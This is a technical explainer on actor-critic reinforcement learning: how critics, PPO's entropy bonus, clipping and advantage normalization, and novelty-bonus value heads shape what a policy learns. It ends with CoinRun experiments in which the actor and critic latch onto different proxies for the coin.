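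For the actor, the more relevant test is whether a critic can tell good next steps from bad ones. The standard critic picked the better of two candidate continuations 60.4% of the time, and the generative critic did so 71.1% of the time. With eight candidates, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, they picked the best one 20.4% and 33.2% of the time. The effect on the policy was smaller. After training, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.90% with the generative critic, 50.39% with a standard one, and about 50% for two methods without a critic. Shan and colleagues suggest that the generative critic stays reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, which would explain why its lead grew during training. Each training step required about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

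*WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects on robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It replaced the usual critic, which sees a single moment, with one that sees several recent observations and also learns to predict what comes next. It measured success rates on the training tasks and on versions with changes in appearance, in instructions or objects, and in execution.

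| Policy | Training tasks, original critic | Training tasks, new critic | Changed tasks, original critic | Changed tasks, new critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 78.8% | 84.4% | 39.3% | 51.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.9% | 91.9% | 49.3% | 64.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.7% | 99.0% | 77.1% | 77.9% |

For π₀.₅, changing the critic barely affected success on the training tasks but raised it by 15 percentage points on the changed tasks. Varying the weight of the critic's prediction task similarly shifted success by up to 2.7 points on the training tasks and 10.6 on the changed ones. The critic can therefore affect how a policy generalizes even when it hardly affects training performance. The size of the effect is uncertain because the table reports no spread between runs for the original critics and OpenVLA-OFT barely improved.

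The paper also maps the critics' outputs across the robot's workspace in unfamiliar scenes. The original critic distinguished less clearly between good and bad positions and gave extreme values at a few points, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

Fei and colleagues then removed the critic from the comparison by fixing its output at 0 for every observation. With the original critic, success on the changed tasks rose early in training and later fell. With the output fixed at 0, the policy did better on the changed tasks at a similar level of success on the training tasks. They conclude only that the overfitting may be linked to the critic.

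Fixing the critic's output at 0 still leaves bias if λ is below 1, because the estimate becomes the sum of the observed rewards discounted by γλ instead of γ, as it was for the new critic in the corridor. With λ = 0.95, a success 100 steps later gets less than 1% of its usual weight. The actor then learns from a more heavily discounted version of the real reward, which may generalize better than learning from the irregular errors of an overfitted critic.

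## What entropy bonuses, clipping and advantage normalization do to the actor's objective

PPO does not use the GAE estimates as they come. Most implementations rescale them, limit how far one batch of data can move the policy, and add a bonus for randomness. The actor's parameters change so as to increase

average of min(r·Ã, clip(r)·Ã) + β·H

where

- r is the probability ratio, meaning the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by its probability when the agent took it
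- clip(r) equals r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the nearer limit outside that range (ε is often 0.2)
- Ã = (A − μ)/σ is the normalized advantage, with μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the estimates in the batch
- H = −Σ π(a|s)·log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, which is 0 if the policy is certain of its action and 0.69 if it picks between two actions with equal probability
- β is the weight of the entropy bonus, written c₂ earlier

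Entropy bonuses, clipping and advantage normalization could each move the optimum, the policy at which exact updates would settle. Each could also change the relative weight of the terms in the objective, or affect only the path that training takes.

| Addition | Moves the optimum? | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Yes | Larger updates for policies that are certain of a wrong action |
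| Clipping | No | Limits the step that one batch supports |
| Normalization | Only by rescaling the entropy bonus | Larger updates when advantages are small |

The path still matters, because a neural policy can get stuck before it reaches an optimum.

### The price of certainty

Suppose again that a policy goes right with probability p and left otherwise, and let D be the difference in value between the two actions. Ignoring normalization, the actor's objective in that state is p·D + β·H plus a constant. Its slope is zero when D = β·log(p/(1 − p)), which gives

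p = 1/(1 + e^(−D/β))

This function is the sigmoid of D/β. The table uses β = 0.01, the weight that Schulman and colleagues chose for Atari games in the PPO paper. (They used no bonus for simulated robots.)

| Difference in value, D | Best probability of going right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.52 |

The entropy bonus largely decides choices between actions of similar value and hardly affects the others. In long tasks, many of these small differences in value add up. In the corridor with 1,000 cells, the action gaps are between 0.0007 and 0.002, so an entropy coefficient of 0.01 favors stepping right with a probability of only 0.52 to 0.55. The gaps change as the policy becomes more random, but always stepping right is clearly not the optimum of this objective.

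The bonus also changes how a policy recovers from a mistake. If z is the gap between the stored preferences for right and left, the expected update to right's preference is

p(1 − p)·(D − β·z)

If a policy goes left 99% of the time when right is better, z, the log-odds of going right, is −4.6. Let D be the expected return from going right minus that from going left. An entropy bonus with coefficient 0.01 enlarges the policy-gradient correction by about 5% if D is 1, and makes it 5.6 times as large if D is 0.01. The bonus therefore barely offsets the vanishing advantages in the states where a mistake loses the most return.

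A strong entropy bonus can make a proxy permanent. In the earlier example, D was 1 and the wall signal had raised z to 4.6 before the coin signal appeared. The agent would follow a displaced coin only once z reached about 10.3, which took about 3,100 updates. With β = 0.1, the updates stop at z = 10, so the agent keeps heading for the wall however long training lasts. With β = 0.01, the limit is 100, so the bonus doesn't prevent the switch. Learning stops in the same way in Brown and Young's fitted model.

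An entropy bonus can help even when the agent has nothing left to discover, although the usual reason for adding one is exploration. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed et al., 2018) showed this on a 5-by-5 grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another, using exact gradients to remove sampling noise. Without the bonus, about 25% of random starting points led to the policy that collects the smaller reward. Around that policy the objective was almost flat, and none of the random directions tested improved it. With an entropy bonus that decayed during training, every run reached the better policy. Because the bonus decayed, it changed the optimization path but not the final objective.

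Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated robots, setting the randomness of the actions directly. On the Hopper and Walker tasks, the more random policies ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times those of the least random one. On HalfCheetah, all settings ended with about the same reward. They used only five random seeds per setting and claim no more than a qualitative trend.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) found almost the reverse in a much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, varying related settings at random and comparing the best configurations for each choice. Entropy bonuses and similar regularizers clearly helped only on HalfCheetah. They suspect that PPO's clipping and a careful choice of starting policy made the bonus redundant on the other robots. Ahmed and colleagues used simpler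 policies and plain REINFORCE, without clipping, which fits this explanation. Neither study tested how the trained policies behaved when the goal moved.

### Clipping and the step from one batch

With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise an action's probability above 1.2 times its old level when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.8 times that level when the advantage is negative.

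| Old probability | Incentive to raise it ends at | Incentive to lower it ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | no limit | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | no limit | 0.792 |

An action that starts with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper clipping limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1 and so its ratio cannot exceed 1.11. The same is true of any action that starts above 0.83.

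Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BandPO* that PPO's clipping tightly limits increases for unlikely actions. An action with a probability of 0.08 may gain only 0.016 per batch, although it has room to gain 0.92. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and isn't clipped, although it moves far more probability than most changes that PPO clips. In language models, the ratios plotted in *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cluster tightly around 1 for words the policy is already certain of, so clipping mostly affects the rare ones.

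Clipping slows recovery when an actor has settled on the wrong action. If the policy picks that action 99% of the time, the rare samples of the better action supply 99% of the expected correction. Clipping removes their gradient once the better action's probability rises from 0.01 to just above 0.012, so most of the remaining correction has to wait for the next batch.

Clipping nevertheless leaves the optimum unchanged. Every cycle starts with all ratios equal to 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. If a policy's expected unclipped update is zero, its expected clipped update is therefore zero too. But real batches are noisy, and after the first step the effects of the upper and lower limits on the ratio do not cancel out. Li, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the upper limit reduced entropy by more than the lower limit raised it, so policies became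 more deterministic even when rewards were random. Clipping can thus work against the entropy bonus. Su and colleagues need a separate error term for clipping in their convergence bound.

Clipping also does not strictly limit the ratio. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the largest ratios during training on a simulated humanoid consistently exceeded 1 + ε. A clipped sample has a gradient of zero, so it does nothing to bring its ratio back within the limit while updates from other samples keep changing the shared parameters.

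How much clipping contributes to PPO's success is disputed. On seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues reported 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit. The negative average came from a single task. Engstrom and colleagues gave the unclipped version a fairer chance by searching over learning rates and implementation details, and trained at least 80 agents for each of these average rewards:

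| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with its usual implementation details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with clipping but without those details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| No clipping, with tuned details | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The paper concludes that clipping is not necessary for high performance. That holds on Humanoid, but standard PPO was clearly better on Walker2d, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The best unclipped agents also used policy learning rates five to eight times smaller than those of standard PPO. These smaller steps seem to have had much of the same effect as clipping, as one would expect if clipping affects only the optimization path.

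Clipping the probability ratio can fail on language models. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so any sound method should approach a perfect score. With λ = 1, PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. Training was stable when they limited the change in probability instead of the ratio.

### The clipped critic loss

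Many PPO programs also clip the critic, which the original paper does not mention. Engstrom and colleagues give the formula for the critic's loss in a state:

max[(V − target)², (clip(V) − target)²]

Here clip(V) keeps the critic's output within ε of what it was before the update. Suppose the old output is 0, the target is 1 and ε is 0.2. Once V passes 0.2, the second term stays at 0.64 and is the larger of the two, so the loss is flat and the critic stops changing. It needs at least five cycles to reach 1. If the coin were worth 10 and the program did not rescale rewards, the critic would need at least fifty.

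The critic's eventual target is unchanged, because the allowed range moves along with its output. But the critic adapts more slowly as the policy changes, and with λ below 1 its remaining errors enter the actor's advantage estimates. Experiments give little reason to clip the critic's loss. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that doing so hurt performance at every threshold they tried. Engstrom and colleagues tested this clipping along with three other implementation details and found that the other three were needed for the best results.

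### Normalization and the weight of the bonus

Programs normalize the advantages for the actor only. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), which applies PPO to dividing goods fairly, describes using the normalized advantages in the actor's loss and the original ones in the critic's targets.

Subtracting the batch mean works like a baseline and does not affect the expected update at the start of a cycle. Dividing by the batch standard deviation σ rescales every advantage equally, so on its own it does not move the optimum. But the entropy bonus is not divided by σ. Maximizing A/σ + β·H is the same as maximizing A + βσ·H, so the bonus has an effective weight of βσ in units of reward. If β = 0.01 and going right is worth 0.01 more than the alternative, the optimal probability of going right is 0.73 when σ is 1, 0.52 when σ is 10, and 0.99995 when σ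 is 0.1.

This is useful because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies σ by ten, so the policy's optimal degree of randomness stays the same. In the 1,000-cell corridor, a batch with σ = 0.01 would reduce the effective entropy weight to 0.0001, and the best probability of stepping right would be at least 0.999 instead of 0.52 to 0.55.

Advantage normalization also makes the actor's objective change during training. As the critic improves and the policy settles, σ usually falls, so the entropy bonus counts for less relative to reward. When the actor and critic share features, normalization also changes the balance between their losses. If rewards grow tenfold, the critic's squared error grows a hundredfold while the actor's normalized term stays the same size, so the critic gains influence over the shared features.

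Normalization has a larger effect on the vanishing updates described earlier. Suppose a batch contains only one kind of two-action decision and the critic is exact. The standard deviation of the advantages is then D·√(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it changes the expected update from p(1 − p)·D to √(p(1 − p)).

| p | Update without normalization, D = 1 | Update with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
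| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With advantage normalization, the actor in the wall-and-coin example would need about 30 updates instead of 3,100 to start following the displaced coin. So an actor that learned a proxy first is less likely to be stuck with it than the vanishing advantages alone would suggest. Real batches mix many states, and the hardest ones keep σ large, so the true speedup is smaller. Adam, the optimizer in most PPO programs, has a similar effect without normalization because it divides each parameter's update by a running measure of recent gradient size. This may be one reason Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalization made little difference on their robots.

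The same division amplifies noise. If the critic is imperfect, the estimates still vary when every true advantage is near zero, and normalization scales that variation up to a standard deviation of 1. Qi, Zhou and Lee observed this in their test on solvable problems, where the normalized advantages grew as the policy approached a perfect score, although the updates should have been shrinking. Without normalization, training reward was about the same and accuracy on a separate set of competition problems was better. On a dataset of about 40,000 problems the gain was modest, which they attributed to training not having converged.

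Qi, Zhou and Lee also object to subtracting the mean, because it can reverse the sign of an advantage. Advantages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.4, so only the last stays positive after subtraction. They argue that this hampers exploration, but they did not test it separately. In experiments by Chung and colleagues, raising the baseline kept policies exploring for longer, which suggests the opposite.

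Several studies isolate the effect of dividing by σ in language-model training without a critic, where each response is scored against others sampled for the same prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both normalize to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a trivial difference in reward affects the policy update as much as a large one. Without the division, training improved faster and reached higher rewards. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that dividing by σ made training unstable when rewards were highly concentrated, and otherwise worked about as well as not dividing.

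*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise when the noise is large compared with the true differences between responses, but has little effect when rewards are sparse and reliable. In its experiments with a noisy learned reward, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses. Unlike batch normalization, group normalization gives each prompt its own σ, so the division changes how much prompts count relative to each other, and a policy that must compromise between them can end up with a different optimum.

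### Where the two objectives part

The entropy bonus is the only term in the actor's loss that rewards something the critic's targets leave out. Suppose an episode has a single decision, where going right earns 0.01 and going left earns 0, the entropy coefficient β is 0.01, and the program does not normalize advantages. The policy that maximizes the actor's objective goes right 73% of the time. Its expected return is 0.0073 and its entropy bonus is 0.0058, for a total of 0.0131, compared with 0.01 for always going right. An accurate PPO critic predicts only the expected return, so it gives this policy a lower value (0.0073) than always going right (0.01).

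This is a choice in PPO's design, and not all actor-critic methods make it. In soft actor-critic, the critic's targets include the entropy bonus, so its prediction for the random policy would be 0.0131. Ahmed and colleagues' formula for the gradient also uses action values that count future entropy. The two designs can lead to different choices. Suppose two doors lead to equal rewards, and behind one of them the agent can pick any of ten equally good paths. Choosing evenly among ten paths has an entropy of 2.3, so with β = 0.01 a critic that counts entropy values that door about 0.023 more, before discounting. PPO's critic values the doors equally, and its actor gets a bonus for being random in its current state but none for moving toward states where it can act randomly without losing much reward.

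Language-model training often has a penalty of a similar kind, for drifting away from a reference model. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, describes the common practice of subtracting it from the reward at every token:

reward − β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability for the same token. Because the penalty is part of the reward, it enters the returns, and the critic learns to predict it. If the penalty were instead added to the actor's loss, like the entropy bonus, the critic would not learn to predict it.

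The entropy bonus can make the actor's optimal policy differ from the one the critic's values favor, but only in how random it is. It gives the actor no reason to prefer following the coin over following the wall. In the training corridor, a policy that follows the coin and one that follows the wall give the same probabilities in every state, so they collect the same return and the same bonus.

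## Separate value heads for exploration and task reward

The critic's targets leave out the entropy bonus in the actor's objective. Designers sometimes also add an exploration reward, which influences the actor much more strongly, and train a separate value head to predict it. The head that predicts task reward can then be accurate even while the actor favors actions that lead to less task reward but more exploration reward.

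### A bonus for novelty

An agent that tries random actions may almost never find a reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under the best play. An intrinsic reward is a bonus that the training program adds to the task reward, usually for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the agent has something to learn from when task rewards are rare. In a small environment, the program can count visits and add a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, which is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting fails in video games because the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice.

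Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a prediction error. Their method, RND, gives each screen to two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed numbers. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent has met to output the same numbers. The bonus for reaching a state s′ is the squared error:

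bonus = ‖predictor(s′) − target(s′)‖²

The error is small for familiar screens and large for unfamiliar ones. In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target network on every input, which would make the bonus vanish even for new screens. A test on images of handwritten digits suggested that ordinary training does not generalize this far. The predictor trained mostly on zeros, and its error on another digit fell only as the training data included more examples of that digit.

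An older kind of bonus rewards the agent for errors in predicting the next screen. It also rewards randomness, because random events stay unpredictable however long the agent trains. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could not predict which room it would be in after its next step. RND avoids this problem because the target network's output depends only on the screen it is given.

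### Why the critic has two heads

Burda and colleagues trained the agent with PPO and gave the critic two heads, which are small output modules on one network. One predicts the return from the task reward, and the other predicts the return from the novelty bonus. The two returns are computed differently.

The novelty return continues after the game ends. If it stopped there, an agent attempting a risky jump toward an unseen room would lose all future novelty reward by failing, and would learn to be too cautious. Failing only sets the agent back by the time needed to play to the same point again.

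Unlike the exploration return, the task return stops when the game ends. Otherwise, an agent could increase its return by repeatedly collecting an early reward and ending the game on purpose. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 now and another in a new game every ten steps is worth about 10.5 if the return continues across games, but only 1 if it stops at the end of the current one.

The two heads also use different discounts. The task head's γ = 0.999 gives a reward 300 steps away 74% of its full weight, while the novelty head's γ = 0.99 gives it 5%.

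Returns are sums of rewards, so the program can compute them separately and add the results. It calculates a GAE advantage estimate from each reward with the matching head, then combines the two:

A = 2·A(task) + 1·A(novelty)

The 2 and 1 are the coefficients that Burda and colleagues list for the two rewards. Their pseudocode shows an unweighted sum and leaves the details to the code, but multiplying a reward by 2 also doubles its advantages, so a weighted sum is the natural interpretation. The actor trains only on A, with the usual PPO update.

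Their ablations on Montezuma's Revenge support some of these choices better than others:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Novelty return continues after the game ends | More rooms explored, similar average score |
| Two heads instead of one, with both returns stopping at the end of the game | Slightly worse |
| Task discount raised from 0.99 to 0.999 | Much higher score |
| Novelty discount then also raised to 0.999 | Lower score |

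Burda and colleagues expected two value heads to help even when both returns followed the same rules, but the heads helped only by allowing the rewards to be treated differently. The size of the discount effects is uncertain, because the scores were very different when they reran the best setting with ten new random seeds. They attribute this to the agent's early choices, such as which way it leaves the first room.

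The complete method reached an average score of 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus, 400 for the bonus based on predicting the next screen, and 4,753 for an average human player. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. On Gravitar, however, the method did not consistently beat plain PPO, and on Pitfall! neither found any positive reward.

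### An accurate task head that the policy overrules

Suppose the agent has to choose between left and right. The table gives the expected return from each action for the two rewards.

| | Left | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task return | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Novelty return | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Combined, with weights 2 and 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | +0.1 |

The task reward favors left by 0.1, which the coefficient doubles to 0.2. Novelty favors right by 0.3. The combined signal favors right by 0.1, so the actor learns to go right even if the task head makes no errors.

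An accurate task head predicts the task return that the current policy will collect, which is 0.501 if the policy goes right 99% of the time. A policy that maximized only task reward could get 0.6. The head's output does not show how much task reward the agent loses because of the novelty bonus.

The disagreement in this example is part of the design. The actor agrees with the critic as a whole, because it is trained to increase 2·V(task) + V(novelty), but it can disagree with the task head. Given these coefficients, the combined signal opposes the task signal whenever the novelty difference has the opposite sign and is more than twice as large. No such rule exists for an actor that heads for the wall and a critic that responds to the coin, because nobody chose those proxies or knows how strongly each network relies on them.

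The coefficients are harder to interpret than the example suggests. The program divides the novelty bonus by a running estimate of the spread of novelty returns, so a coefficient of 1 does not refer to a fixed amount of novelty. It also limits each task reward to between −1 and 1, so an item worth 1,000 points counts no more than one worth 100, and the task head does not predict the game score. More importantly, the coefficients describe only how training combines the two signals in the states the agent visits, not which features either head or the actor relies on. In the training corridor, a task head could still base its predictions on the distance to the wall.

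### When the novelty wears off

As the agent revisits states, the predictor's error there shrinks, and the task reward again determines which action the combined signal favors. If the novelty difference in the example fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, it would drop from 0.3 to 0.2 once n had grown by a factor of 2.25. After that, the combined signal would favor left.

The policy may take longer to change than the signal does. Suppose it goes right 99% of the time when the bonus disappears, leaving a weighted difference of 0.2 in favor of left. With a step size of 1 and no advantage normalization or entropy bonus, the policy would need about 270 exact updates to become as likely to go left as right. It would need only about 46 if the factor p(1 − p) stayed at its maximum of 0.25 instead of shrinking the updates.

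The opposite problem is a bonus that fades before the policy has learned from it. Burda and colleagues describe the novelty rewards as stepping stones to nearby unseen states, and the policy has to exploit these rewards before they disappear. When they increased the number of parallel games from 32 to 128, they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the new data so that it would not learn faster than before. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND, the disappearance of the bonus and the need to initialize the random network properly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) changes the target from a fixed output to a sample from a normal distribution, partly so that researchers can analyze how the bonus converges.

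There is little direct evidence on whether exploratory habits outlast the bonus. Burda and colleagues never removed the bonus after training to test this. They did observe that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped between laser gates. They suggest that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach and so are rare in the agent's experience. If so, the agent was still responding to the bonus, and its behavior is not evidence of a leftover habit.

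Brown and Young's maze agents come closer to a test. Their early goals persisted through later training, but the agents had learned to reach particular objects, and a general tendency to explore might fade more easily.

Removing the influence of novelty from a PPO actor also requires further training, because the actor chooses actions without using either value head.

### Keeping exploration adjustable

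Later work made exploration a setting of the agent. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a bonus that does not fade, calculated by multiplying two measures of novelty. The first measures how much the current state differs from those the agent has already visited in the same episode, and it resets each episode. The second is based on the RND error and slowly declines over training, but only to a multiplier of 1, so the agent still receives a bonus for new states within an episode.

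"Never Give Up" notes that a policy trained on this bonus would always be partly driven by it, and that the exploratory behavior "cannot be easily turned off". Its agent therefore learns 32 policies in one network. Each maximizes the task reward plus β times the bonus, with its own β between 0 and 0.3, which the network receives as an input. Setting β to 0 selects a policy trained only on the task reward. The agent uses Q-learning and has no separate actor, so changing β changes the action values and therefore the actions directly.

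In the example, weights of 2 and 1 correspond to β = 0.5, so the agent goes right. It would go left if β were below one third.

The table compares the base algorithm without a bonus, a single policy with β = 0.3, and the β = 0 policy from the set of 32.

| Game | No bonus | Single policy, β = 0.3 | Policy with β = 0, from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
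| Pong | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Breakout | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| Beam Rider | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

On Pong, a permanent bonus badly distorts the policy, but the β = 0 policy almost completely avoids the damage. On Pitfall!, the β = 0 policy also benefits from what the exploring policies discovered. It scores lower on Breakout and Beam Rider, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that training on the bonus still interferes slightly with the task policy through the shared network. But the single policy with β = 0.3 did better on both games despite the bonus, so the lower scores may come from fitting 32 policies into one network.

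A follow-up, Agent57, gave the two rewards separate networks. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, had found that a single value function for both rewards could be unstable, especially when one reward was much larger, rarer or noisier than the other. They split the action values into two parts:

Q = Q(task) + β·Q(novelty)

Both parts evaluate the policy that maximizes their sum, so Q(task), like the task head in the example, predicts the task return of an agent that may be exploring. In each episode, another component chooses one of 32 pairs of β and discount factor, favoring pairs that have recently earned a high game score. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games; Never Give Up had exceeded it on 51. The gain can't be attributed to the split alone, because Agent57 also used different discounts and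 training sequences twice as long.

### One head for each reward

Researchers now also use separate heads when every reward is something they want. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained an image generator with PPO on three rewards, each with a weight of 1. CLIP measures how well an image matches its text prompt, HPSv2.1 predicts human preferences, and GenEval checks whether the requested objects are present. They compared a critic with one head per reward to one with a single shared head.

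| Critic | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head per reward | 0.290 | 0.344 | 0.499 |
| Single shared head | 0.280 | 0.314 | 0.424 |

The separate heads did better on all three, although the comparison does not include variation between runs. This differs from the RND result, where two heads brought no benefit when the returns followed the same rules. The difference may be due to scale. Burda and colleagues rescaled the novelty bonus, while Liang and colleagues did not rescale their rewards, so a shared head had to fit three different ranges.

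Because γ and λ were both 1, the critic acted only as a baseline, so the separate heads must have helped mainly by reducing noise in the individual updates.

In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to robots that perform long, multi-step tasks. Their critic predicts a separate value for each subgoal, and a single policy learns to maximize a weighted sum of these values, with weights that change as the robot completes subgoals. For comparison, they also trained a critic with one output on the summed subgoal rewards. With fixed weights, the two approaches are equivalent in theory, but the single-output critic failed to learn the harder household tasks and needed more data on the others.

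In another variant, the critic still learned every subgoal's value, but the policy used only the value of the final goal. On the household tasks, this policy clearly outperformed one whose critic was trained only on the final reward. Both policies had the same objective, so the improvement came from what the critic learned. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that learning to predict nearby subgoals gives the shared network features that also help predict the distant goal.

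They also tested the critic without updating the policy. A fixed policy proposed four action sequences, and the robot carried out the one that the critic rated highest. On a tea-arranging task, the success rate rose from 23% to 55% with the subgoal critic and stayed at 23% with a critic trained only on the final reward. On a tool-hanging task, it rose from 32% to 77% with the subgoal critic and to 44% with the other critic. The comparison somewhat favors the subgoal critic, because its weights depended on which subgoals the robot had completed, and the other critic did not receive this information.

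## Evidence from CoinRun that actor and critic learn different proxies

In CoinRun, an actor and a critic learned different proxies under ordinary PPO with one reward and one value head, without a novelty bonus intended to make the policy depart from what the task head favors. Langosco and colleagues ran the experiment to study how policies misgeneralize, then examined the critic. It appears to be the only published experiment that directly compares an actor with its critic.

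The agent starts at the left of a generated level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach the coin. Training used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, or about 3,050 PPO cycles of 65,536 steps each. The paper's appendix lists λ as 0.95, γ as 0.999, the entropy weight as 0.01 and the clipping limit as 0.2, all common choices. At these values of λ and γ, critic errors that persist over many states reach the actor almost in full.

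The network sees one screen at a time and has no memory, so neither the actor nor the critic could tell how many steps had passed unless something on the screen indicated it. Because they share one convolutional network, any difference between them must come from how each uses the same features. The finding that separate networks encode different information therefore cannot explain the difference.

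### The policy ignored a moved coin

The agent learned to reach the coin reliably in the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random accessible spot, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. This behavior was consistent across several random seeds.

Shah and colleagues trained ten agents with V-MPO, a different algorithm that also fits a policy and a value network, and gave the network a memory. These agents also ran to the end of the level and typically missed a coin placed in the middle. They earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they probably collected coins only when they happened to run into them.

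Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a scripted agent that chose randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. With so many levels the gap is unlikely to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was only better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The lead author worked at Aligned AI and the paper presents a proprietary remedy for the problem, so the team had a reason to want the standard agent to look bad, but their result agrees with the other two.

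It is less clear whether the policy was completely indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin and reached the end less often than they calculated for a policy that could not see the coin, which could mean that the coin attracted it slightly. Shah and colleagues found that the coin's visibility had almost no effect. The two studies used different algorithms and measures, and neither result changes the main finding.

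### How many moved coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Placing it randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced this further.

This effect is surprisingly large given how little return was at stake. Armstrong and colleagues' figures imply that a policy that runs right misses about 41% of randomly placed coins, so moving 2% of the coins would lose it the reward in only about 0.8% of training levels. Episode length may help explain why such a small loss mattered, though nobody has tested this. An agent that misses the coin can stand at the wall until the level ends at 1,000 steps. If we assume a successful level takes 100 steps, the levels with missed coins could supply up to 8% of the recorded steps, and in many of those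 steps the best move is to turn back.

The 2% figure does not carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%. In their own grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents using PPO and a similar network, with goal and proxy differing in 0.001% to 10% of levels. When the proxy for cheese was a corner of the maze, the mouse misgeneralized until the share of these levels reached about 10%. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

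The kind of variation matters as well as the amount. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and these agents later found coins anywhere in the level. The researchers chose coin positions in steps of a tenth of the level's length, so the coin was short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. In a maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

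### What the critic responded to

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by collecting 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaging the critic's outputs for each combination. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

An accurate critic would also give high values near the end of a training level, where the agent has survived most of the hazards and is about to collect 10 points. Comparing the critic's values for images of the end of a level with and without a coin is more informative. An agent beside the coin will collect it, but without a coin this policy will run into the wall and most likely collect nothing, so an accurate critic's values for the two cases would differ by nearly the whole reward.

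The critic did not track the reward in either sense distinguished earlier. Its output was the same without a coin, so it was not tracking the coin. It also gave high values in places where the policy was about to fail, so it was not predicting the return that this policy would get.

The comparison could have missed a small effect because the 950 images were split across several stages and two conditions, so each average covers only some of them. Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions in different images. But a critic that tracked the coin would have produced a large difference at the end of the level, which a sample of this size should have revealed.

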